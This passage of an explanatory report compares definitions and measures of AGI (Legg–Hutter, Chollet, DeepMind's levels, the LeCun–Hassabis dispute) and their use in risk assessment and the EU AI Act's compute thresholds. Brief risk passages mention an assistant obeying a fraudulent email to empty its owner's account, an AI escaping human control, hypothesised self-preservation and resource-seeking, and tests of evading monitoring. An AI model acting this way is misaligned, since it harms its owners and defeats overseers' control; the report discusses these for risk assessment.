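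| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 |

The specialist wins, although it fails completely in two of the three environments. A defender of the formula can reply that the example is too small. If the remaining environments share the last 1/8 of the weight and the generalist scores 0.5 there too, its total rises to 0.5, tying the specialist. The specialist does this well only because a single environment carries half of the weight. An environment that takes a 20-bit program to describe has a weight of about one millionth, so an agent needs to succeed in a great many such environments to get a high total.

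Legg and Hutter make this argument with Deep Blue. Chess takes a long program to describe, so its weight is tiny, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing in other environments. They compare it with a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, takes the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. This learner would play chess very badly, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it can learn simple regularities in almost any environment.

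The full sum favors success across many environments, but mainly simple ones. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those that need 100 or fewer. Suppose the environments up to some level of complexity carry 90% of the weight. An agent that is perfect up to that level and scores zero beyond it gets a total of 0.9, the same as an agent that scores 0.9 in every environment. An agent that is perfect everywhere gets only 0.1 more, however demanding the more complex environments are.

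Complexity is also different from difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that is still easy because it pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They deliberately weight environments by complexity, since Occam's razor concerns how complicated the world is, not how hard it is to do well there. As a result, the weighted sum is not the area under an agent characteristic curve, and it measures neither capability nor generality on its own.

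Another problem is that the weights, like Levin's scale of difficulty, depend on the programming language, or in theoretical terms on the choice of a reference machine. If a different machine swapped the weights of 1/2 and 1/8 in the example, the specialist's score would fall from 0.5 to 0.125, while the generalist's would stay at 0.44 because it does equally well everywhere. Legg and Hutter knew that the choice could change how agents rank but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines. Leike and Hutter (2015) concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". According to *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a suitable choice of machine can make any software agent optimal.

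No program can compute Legg and Hutter's score exactly, because none can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and offer the formula as a definition rather than a test.

### Goertzel on breadth and Chollet on learning

Goertzel responded by measuring breadth separately from capability. His *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) builds on Legg and Hutter but lets the tester choose which goals and environments matter, and adds a measure of how general a system is. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) restates this second measure as "intellectual breadth" and describes it as "largely orthogonal" to capability, meaning that the two vary mostly independently.

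The measure is an entropy, a quantity that is low when something is concentrated in one place and high when it is spread out. If we leave out the parts of the definition that deal with time and computing resources, the calculation has two steps. First, find the share p of the agent's weighted success that comes from each environment. Then calculate

breadth = −Σ p × log₂ p

The table applies this to the same three environments.

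| Scores | Weighted sum | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.38 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.38 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.38 | 0.92 |

The second and third agents have the same breadth although one is five times as successful, so the measure does separate breadth from level. But the last two agents also have the same breadth, even though one fails only in the most complex environment and the other only in the simplest, because an entropy doesn't depend on which environments an agent fails in. If the more complex environments are also harder here, only the agent that fails in the simplest one has the kind of gap that low generality is meant to capture.

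Chollet changed what is being measured. His "skill-acquisition efficiency" gives no credit for a skill as such. In simplified form, the efficiency on one task is

efficiency = novelty of the task / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Novelty here means how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. If two systems each start with 10 units of built-in knowledge and master the same task, one after 10 units of experience and the other after 90, the first is five times as efficient because it used 20 units in total rather than 100. A chess program with a vast number of stored positions could play better than either system and still get a lower score.

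Chollet averages learning efficiency over a range of tasks, so the average also combines two properties: how efficiently a system learns and how many of the tasks it can learn. A system that learns half the tasks with an efficiency of 2 and can't learn the rest has the same average as one that learns all of them with an efficiency of 1.

Legg and Hutter include only some kinds of efficiency in their definition of intelligence. They leave out computing resources because, they write, if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person for having a smaller brain. But their formula gives higher scores to agents that learn from less data, since an agent that takes longer to work out an environment misses rewards in the meantime.

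### Morris and colleagues' grid

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, takes a more practical approach. It sorts AI systems into a grid by how well they perform and whether they are narrow or general. A narrow system does one task or a clearly limited set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Performance | Compared with people | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
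|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | at least the median skilled adult | voice assistants such as Siri | none |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | grammar checkers | none |
| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none |

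The grid is a clear improvement on a single scale. Deep Blue and ChatGPT are in different rows and columns, so nobody has to decide which is "more" of an AGI. The grid also lets someone describe a system as general without claiming that it performs well, which is roughly how Morris and colleagues described ChatGPT.

A system's performance rating depends on how it does on most tasks. In 2023 the best language models were competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but Morris and colleagues rated them as "emerging" because they were not competent at most others. The rule is sensible, but it hides gaps. A system that performs at expert level on 60% of tasks and fails the other 40% could get the same rating as one that performs at expert level on all of them.

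Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to the other axis, generality. They argue that it comes in degrees, so two columns are too few, and they use five levels instead. The lowest is for systems that do a single task, and the highest is for systems that can do the full range of things people do. Each level in between covers more tasks and domains than the one below it. A Go program belongs at the lowest level. A chatbot that writes, translates and programs but can't drive a car belongs somewhere in the middle, whereas on the grid it would have to be classified simply as general.

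Their objection is right about breadth, since no natural boundary separates a "limited set" of tasks from a "wide range", but it doesn't address the hidden 40%. Both schemes count the kinds of task a system covers, and neither records whether the system fails easy tasks in the domains it is supposed to cover.

### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects an assumption shared by everyone discussed so far, that people are general, or at least general enough to serve as a benchmark. He told a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks the phrase means human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialized.

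He had been making the argument for some time. At a talk that Columbia Engineering described, he said that people can consider only the problems they can imagine. People who list the tasks they know of and find that humans can do most of them therefore learn very little about how general human intelligence is, because the list leaves out tasks far outside human ability. In another talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called "AGI" a misnomer and proposed "advanced machine intelligence" instead.

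LeCun's main example on the podcast was chess. He said people are bad at it because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves. He also said that computers mastered calculus decades ago, while robots still can't do what a cat can.

The chess example is about level of skill. A person can learn the rules in an afternoon and play a recognizable game, but a computer plays much better. An agent that played every board game as well as a decent amateur would lose to specialist programs at all of them and still be extremely general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), whose four authors include LeCun, also gives the example of echolocation. This is better evidence of a limit on breadth, because bats can echolocate and people mostly can't do it well.

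Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent in the kind of problem it is learning. But he wrote that, in theory, a general system can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He counts human brains and today's large AI models as approximately general in this sense. He also drew the opposite conclusion from the chess example, saying he was impressed that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

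Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two ideas. They say people have neither kind of intelligence, since real brains have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The arithmetic supports them, since even with just ten yes-or-no facts, there are about 10^308 possible rules that give a yes or no answer to every combination. With fifty facts, writing down a typical rule would take about 140 terabytes.

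However, almost all of those rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn. If being general means being able to handle them, no finite system could be general, and the word would no longer distinguish a person from a pocket calculator. Hassabis's version includes too much. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory and time could also run any program, so universality in theory separates brains from calculators but not from laptops. In the discussion at Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Kenny Easwaran adds that a universal machine usually runs another machine's program much more slowly than the original, so if intelligence includes acting in time, the universal machine may be much less intelligent.

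LeCun's claim is therefore mostly about breadth, measured against all possible tasks, while Hassabis's is about learning without practical limits, so both can be true. Legg and Hutter, whose definition is the best-known account of universal intelligence, called the human brain "quite specialised" and wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

The remaining factual question is how well people learn tasks very unlike the ones they evolved to do. Goldfeder and colleagues think people adapt superbly within the evolved range and poorly outside it. Hassabis's example of the airliner is hard to explain on their view, because people didn't evolve to design aircraft. Their only possible reply is that engineering draws on evolved skills such as planning and spatial reasoning. The question is hard to settle without a way to measure how far a new task is from an evolved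 one, and nobody in the exchange proposed such a measure.

The two men disagreed more about the word than about the state of the technology. Fortune (2026) reported that at the World Economic Forum a month later, both said large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis described current systems as "nowhere near" AGI. Later in 2026, Hassabis said he thought AGI was possible within five years.

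### Adaptability in place of AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues want to abandon the term "AGI". They sort existing definitions by whether a system must be able to do the tasks straight away or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work", while Hassabis has described it as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that people can. The following comparison also includes the level of capability each definition requires.

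| Definition | Level | Tasks | Do or learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | a scale with no threshold | every computable environment | do, and learn along the way |
| Chollet | a scale with no threshold | any chosen range | learn |
| OpenAI's charter | better than people | most economically valuable work | do |
| Hassabis | comparable to people | nearly all human cognitive tasks | do |
| *A Definition of AGI* | a well-educated adult | ten cognitive domains | mostly do |
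| Goldfeder and colleagues | better than people | all human tasks and useful ones beyond them | learn |

Hassabis defines AGI by the ability to do tasks, but he defended human generality by the ability to learn them, and someone could accept either position without the other.

The last row is the replacement Goldfeder and colleagues propose, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with this intelligence can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills.

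They reject three alternative definitions. A definition that covers everything computable isn't feasible, because finite resources spread over infinitely many tasks leave nothing for each one. A definition that covers only human tasks contradicts the word "general". And testers couldn't assess a definition based on performance without an endless list of benchmarks.

The first objection is weak against Legg and Hutter's formula, which can give an agent a score even if no agent can reach the maximum. The formula also gives nearly all the weight to simple environments, so a finite agent could score high without doing well in most of the infinitely many others. Goldfeder and colleagues use the same objection against Morris and colleagues, whose grid compares systems with skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. That range is finite, and people can collectively do all the tasks in it, so it is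 hard to see why no machine could.

They acknowledge that their second objection is about a word, but they think the word matters because a whole field uses it to name its goal. If researchers believe people are general, they may aim to copy people and neglect things people can't do.

The paper's positive argument is that specialized systems outperform general ones. It cites AlphaFold, which succeeded because its designers focused entirely on one scientific problem, and predicts that a system built to fold both proteins and laundry will do worse at each task than a specialized system. It also cites "negative transfer", where training a model on one task makes it worse at another. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that a single large model could still do both jobs well if different parts of it handled different requests, but they regard this as internal specialization. A user who sees only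 the results would have no reason to care about that distinction, because the system would still have great breadth for them.

A system that can learn to beat people at *any* human task must be able to learn a very wide range of things, so the definition still demands generality, but in learning instead of performance. The proposed measure, speed of learning, doesn't test for this. It measures level, and a system might learn board games in seconds but never manage to learn plumbing. A tester would need to measure speed on many different kinds of task, which brings back the endless list that was supposed to be the problem with measuring performance. The paper also leaves open what makes a task useful, although the definition depends on it.

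### Chen and colleagues' case that AGI has arrived

In a February 2026 *Nature* Comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks answered that it does. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had made a similar claim in 2023 in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that language models were the first true AGI in the way that ENIAC, finished in 1945, was the first true general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people could program it to do almost any calculation. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based their claim purely on the breadth of the models' abilities and allowed that the level was still low.

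Chen and colleagues make a claim about capability as well as generality. Johnson explains in an article for the University of California that they require both breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They consider it unfair to require that a general intelligence be perfect, master every subject, work the way a human mind does or surpass people. People count as generally intelligent even though no individual is perfect or has mastered every subject.

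With those requirements gone, they look at evidence in three tiers, as one might when judging a person.

1. At the first tier, a system holds an adequate conversation and has basic literacy.
2. At the second, it wins gold medals in academic olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
3. At the third, it makes revolutionary discoveries.

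Chen and colleagues say that current models have reached the first two tiers and that hardly any people reach the third. For the first tier, Johnson mentions an experiment in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans.

The argument is strongest against critics who hold machines to a higher standard than people. For example, a critic who says that a model can't be generally intelligent because it sometimes states falsehoods confidently has to explain why people, who also do this, still count as generally intelligent.

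But comparing a model with an individual excuses only its failures at things many people can't do, not at things nearly everyone can. People who can't do surgery or write software are still considered generally intelligent. Almost every adult can remember yesterday's conversation, though, and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in *A Definition of AGI*. David Duffy gives a good answer to this in the comments at Daily Nous. He compares language models to patients with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which can leave a person unable to form new memories, and says that such people are still generally intelligent. That seems right about the patients, but many of them can't live or work without help, so calling them generally intelligent tells an employer little.

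Other critics thought that Chen and colleagues had changed definitions partway through. Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Later, answering the objection that models have no bodies, they say that requiring motor skills is an anthropocentric bias and give the example of an intelligent alien who communicates only by radio. Daniel Story, another commenter, replied that the definition was anthropocentric to begin with. If controlling a body counts as one of the cognitive tasks people do, the alien may be intelligent but doesn't meet the definition. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, similarly criticizes the Comment for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though these were obviously the same.

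### Replies about reliability

The most detailed reply is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, the long version of a letter they published in *Nature*. They argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence that carries over to unfamiliar situations, and that high benchmark scores are poor evidence of this because developers can train models on material that resembles the tests. The Turing test is also easy to game; the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled judges with conversational tricks.

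The earliest known definition of AGI, Gubrud's from 1997, was already about replacing people in industrial and military operations. Treating economic definitions as a recent weakening of the term therefore oversimplifies its history, because there was never one original standard that everyone else later abandoned.

Their claim about reliability is more important, and separate from the question of what the word meant. They cite medical research in which models still answered correctly when essential information was missing, which suggests they weren't using it, and became unstable when the questions changed slightly. In this report's terms, that is a claim of low generality. Chen and colleagues have evidence of high capability and considerable breadth. A model that wins an olympiad medal but fails an easy question with unusual wording fits both descriptions, so the two sides contradict each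 other less on this point than they seem to.

They do disagree about how common such failures are, which researchers can test. Benchmarks graded by difficulty suit this better than olympiads because they include easy questions. Zhou and colleagues found such failures in 2024, but the models they tested are now old.

Some of the reply's other evidence is now out of date. It says that models struggle with long tasks, but METR estimates that the best ones now complete tasks that take a person about a week. It plays down AI's solutions to open mathematical problems because some of the problems were merely obscure, but AI systems have since solved very famous ones. Its economic evidence includes an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Even if that estimate is right, slow adoption could explain the small gain just as well as missing abilities could, and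 Chen and colleagues had already said that profitability is not a test of intelligence.

### Replies about process and learning

Several critics would reject the conclusion even if models never made a mistake. At Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised the old objection that a big enough table listing a good reply to every possible message could pass any typed test, but nobody would call the table intelligent. Such a table wouldn't fit in the visible universe, but Maudlin thinks it proves that behavior alone can't define intelligence. When we credit other people with intelligence, we also know that they have human brains and haven't looked up the answers. He compares this to recognizing fruit in a shop, where a glance is normally enough, but not if you know that someone has been filling the shelves with convincing fakes.

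In *AI and the human mind*, a short letter in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we don't need to attribute intelligence to language models to explain what they do. We know how they work, because people built them to predict the next piece of text, and Vannacci considers that mechanism a sufficient explanation. Human behavior is different, in Vannacci's view, because nobody yet knows how the mind produces it, so we have no alternative to explaining it by intelligence.

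This argument proves too much, because if neuroscientists ever fully worked out the brain's mechanism, the same reasoning would imply that intelligence had never been needed to explain human behavior either. Vannacci could answer that people count as intelligent whatever the mechanism turns out to be, because we got the concept from them. But then the argument would depend on how much a model resembles a person rather than on whether we know its mechanism. Maudlin's version is stronger because it treats the origin of the behavior as one piece of evidence among others, so he could still be persuaded that a machine was intelligent if it worked sufficiently like a person.

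*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the disagreement to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. None of the measures in this report tests whether functionalism is true. Capability, generality and breadth all describe success at tasks, and Maudlin's table would score very high on all three. People who disagree about functionalism could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the system is intelligent.

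The disagreement about learning is different because learning does show up in behavior. Critics often point out that children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. This defends the level of the skills models already have, but the objection was about skills they don't have yet. The slow learner is as good at chess, but will be a beginner for years at a game invented last month.

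The objection would therefore count heavily against current models under Chollet's definition or that of Goldfeder and colleagues, but under the definition in OpenAI's charter it would matter only if the work kept changing. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead development of Google's Gemini models, takes a position somewhere in between. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he said in 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but that they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

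## Risk assessment and law

People who assess the risks of an AI system need to know how hard a task it can handle and where it is likely to fail, but they don't have to decide whether it is AGI. In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) argue that describing a system by its "intelligence level" hides this information, and they propose assessing capability, generality and control separately. The European Union's AI Act also distinguishes generality from capability, although regulators estimate both from the amount of computation used to train a model.

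### Capability, generality and control

Burden and Hernández-Orallo define capability as the area under the agent characteristic curve, as the 2021 paper does, but measure generality by how steeply the curve falls. Control is how reliably and deliberately an agent acts. The more control an agent has, the more similar the situations it goes through each time it attempts a task.

Greater capability can raise or lower risk. A weak system is dangerous if people depend on it, but its failures are fairly easy to foresee. A stronger system finds solutions that its designers didn't think of, with side effects they didn't expect. Once it is better than they are at a task, they can't fully predict what it will do. If they could always predict a chess program's next move, for example, they could play as well as the program.

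Burden and Hernández-Orallo argue that generality makes a system's failures easier to predict but also makes its safety harder to guarantee, two claims that seem to conflict.

The argument about prediction compares systems of equal capability. Suppose that, on a difficulty scale from 0 to 10, one system solves every task up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder, while another solves half of the tasks at every difficulty. If a company gives them only tasks below difficulty 4, the first system, which is more general, never fails, while the second fails half the time. Limiting task difficulty therefore prevents failures only in the more general system.

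The general system also fails every task above 5, where the other still succeeds half the time. If mistakes on hard tasks do the most damage and the company can't keep such tasks away from the system, the general system may be more dangerous. Its predictability is useful only to someone who can judge beforehand how difficult tasks are and send the hard ones elsewhere.

The argument about guarantees concerns breadth. A system that does three kinds of task needs three sets of safety checks, plus checks on three pairs of tasks, while one that does 300 kinds has 44,850 pairs to check. The pairs matter because two skills that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, an assistant that can both read email and make payments might obey a fraudulent message and empty its owner's account. A very general system could therefore be very hard to certify as safe, even if everyone knows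 which tasks it can complete.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo use "control" to mean both reliability and power over the environment, which a system could use to restrict what others can do. Reliability lowers risk only if the system's goals are acceptable, since a system that reliably pursues a harmful goal is worse than an erratic one. Power over the environment can increase a system's capability and generality by making new actions possible, and a capable, general system may find weaknesses in its surroundings that give it more power.

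### Agents on a grid

To show how someone might measure these factors, Burden and Hernández-Orallo describe a simple world. An agent moves one cell at a time on a rectangular grid and has a fixed number of steps to reach a goal. Some grids contain pits, and an agent that falls into one can't get out. The definitions are:

- difficulty of a grid = 1 − the chance that an agent moving at random reaches the goal
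- control in a grid = the maximum possible entropy − the entropy of the cells the agent visits
- risk = the chance that the agent falls into a pit

Entropy is high here when the agent's visits are spread over many cells. The paper defines these measures but reports no experiments with them, on grids or on real systems. Working through the definitions by hand still shows some of their strengths and weaknesses.

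If the grids cover every difficulty from 0 to 1, and goals in the upper and lower halves are equally hard to reach, three very different agents have the same capability.

| Agent | Success rate at difficulty h | Capability | What predicts its failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every grid up to difficulty 0.5 | 100%, then 0% | 0.5 | difficulty |
| Reaches only goals in the upper half | 50% | 0.5 | position of the goal |
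| Moves at random | 1 − h | 0.5 | difficulty gives only the odds |

Burden and Hernández-Orallo expect the random agent to score low, but by their definitions it gets half the maximum capability. A tester would need to measure capability relative to this baseline.

Generality makes an agent's failures easier to predict from difficulty, which is useful when nobody knows where the agent's gaps are. But a specialist with well-understood limits can be just as predictable. For example, the agent that reaches only goals in the upper half is not general, but a tester who notices the pattern can predict its failures perfectly.

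Burden and Hernández-Orallo also claim that an agent with more control will have less risk, because it strays less from the path to the goal. However, they average control only over the grids where the agent almost always succeeds. An agent in a pit can't reach the goal, so if it succeeds at least 95% of the time in a grid, its risk there is at most 5%. Most of the danger is in the grids the average leaves out. An agent that walks straight to the goal in 60% of grids and straight into a pit in the rest has high control and a risk of 40%. An agent that wanders but succeeds at least 95% of the time in every grid has less control and a risk of at most 5%.

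### A dangerous specialist and a modest generalist

One system could design toxins as well as the best chemists but do nothing else, while another, an office assistant, could handle letters, schedules, bookkeeping and customer questions about as well as a new employee.

The toxin designer's main hazard is misuse. It can't choose a target, buy equipment or deceive a supplier, so a person would have to do those things. Restricting who can use it would remove much of the danger. It could also cause accidents if a laboratory trusted its results without checking them properly.

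The assistant's hazards come from the number and variety of its uses. If it makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks and handles 100 million tasks a day, it makes 10,000 serious mistakes a day. Every copy has the same flaws, so many businesses could have the same problem at once. Restricting access is less practical because the assistant's value comes from how many people can use it, and nobody can list all its uses in advance.

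A single intelligence level would hide these differences. Suppose a regulator scores the toxin designer and the assistant from 0 to 100 on ten kinds of task. The toxin designer gets 95 on one and 0 on the rest, an average of 9.5, while the assistant gets 40 on everything. A rule that required inspections for averages above 30 would cover the assistant but not the toxin designer. Using each system's highest score instead would cover the toxin designer, but also a chess program that scores 95 at chess.

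Measuring capability and generality separately doesn't solve this problem either, because neither measure shows *which* tasks a system can do. A regulator also needs an ability profile that includes the dangerous skills.

Someone who prefers a single level can reply that the most serious scenarios require both high capability and wide competence. An AI that escaped human control would probably need to break into computers, persuade people, obtain money and plan far ahead. Burden and Hernández-Orallo accept that the combination is especially risky. They cite Steve Omohundro's hypothesis that such systems may try to preserve themselves and acquire resources, because both would help with almost any goal. If only systems with both properties can cause a catastrophe, one number that rises with both might be enough to identify them.

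This reply is persuasive for an AI that acts alone, but the number would have to penalize gaps heavily. Suppose a plan has six steps that need different skills, and it fails if any step fails. A system with an 84% chance at each step completes the plan 35% of the time. Another system has a 99% chance at five steps and 10% at the sixth. Its average is also 84%, but it completes the plan less than 10% of the time.

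If a person helps the uneven system with the step it is bad at, and that step then always succeeds, the system's chance of completing the task rises to 95%. It is therefore potentially the more dangerous of the two, although a single score that penalized gaps would rank it as safer. Misuse generally works this way, because people supply the skills that the system lacks.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has a category for general models and a stricter one for those that are also highly capable. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with that year's amendments marked, gives the current definition of a general-purpose AI model, which "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This standard requires breadth and a minimum level of performance. A model can meet it and still fail many easy tasks,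 which makes sense for a safety law because an unreliable model with many uses can do harm in many places.

Systemic risk is a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to, for example, health, security or fundamental rights.

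The stricter category therefore requires both generality and capability, which fits the view that the worst scenarios need both. It excludes the toxin designer, however skilled, because that system isn't general-purpose, and the office assistant, however widely used, because it is less capable than the best models. Other parts of the Act may still apply to these systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

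In practice, the Commission relies on compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a model's training.

| Category | Legal definition | Compute indicator |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | significant generality and competence at a wide range of tasks | more than 10²³ operations |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | capabilities that match or exceed the most advanced models | more than 10²⁵ operations |

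According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the 2025 guidelines also require a general-purpose model to be able to generate text, audio, images or video. A model can also come under the systemic-risk rules by meeting other criteria in the Act. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes that the 10²³ threshold is only an "indicative criterion".

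The condition about outputs is the only part of the test that concerns breadth, and it is crude. A chess program that produces only moves doesn't meet it, however much compute was used to train it, but a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train and can write only legal contracts does, because contracts are text. To exclude that model, the Commission would have to go back to the legal definition.

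A model that was among the best when it came out may stay above the 10²⁵ training-compute threshold long after it has stopped meeting the legal definition of high-impact capabilities. The standard for meeting that definition rises whenever the best models improve, but the compute used to train an existing model stays the same.

The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. Orrick expects them to change as the technology advances (*EU Commission*, 2025). On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

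The amendments, which came into force a few days earlier, postponed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months and added two prohibited practices, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes. Osborne Clarke's copy shows no changes to the definitions of general-purpose models, high-impact capabilities or systemic risk.

### Why regulators use compute

Compute is attractive to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A common approximation for language models is

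operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. A model with 1 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs about 10²³ operations, and one with 100 billion parameters and the same text needs about 10²⁵. Nobody has to agree on a test, and a developer can't lower the figure by training the model to do badly on one. A high threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford such large training runs.

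Compute has also been a reasonable guide to performance, since models with more compute usually do better on most benchmarks when developers use similar methods. As Kearns's data showed, larger models have tended to be better at more things, so compute could serve as a measure of both breadth and capability. As with the teacher who inferred two properties from her pupils' total scores, this inference is sound only as long as new models resemble the old ones.

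### Anthropic's evidence on compute

Better training methods make compute a worse guide to capability, because they let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, presents data on how the company's models had improved. Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capability in recent years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in any single training run.

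California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their threshold at 10²⁶, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Kaplan's evidence therefore shows that some of the most capable models fall below the American threshold, but not that any fall below the European one. Anthropic has said that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶, without giving exact figures. In a discussion at *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" is also consistent with the strongest models, such as Claude Fable, having used more.

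Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently. But any fixed threshold will become less useful as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²⁴ in a little over two years. Lowering the threshold by a factor of ten would therefore offset about two years of improvement.

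Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it to run experiments and generate training data. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A rule based on a developer's total spending would easily identify Anthropic, even if each of its models fell below the threshold, but it would not identify which models were dangerous.

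OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss to set limits on development. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objects that it does not measure improvements from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn from rewards. He compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

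| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Developers could also make a model's loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. Total compute at least includes reinforcement learning, but doesn't show how much a model gained from it.

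Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The index is closer than compute to what the law is about, because it measures what models can do. But like Epoch AI's original index, it mixes capability with generality, so the toxin designer could score low. The tests of evading monitoring avoid this problem by measuring one dangerous skill directly. Regulators worried about toxins would need a separate test for toxin design.
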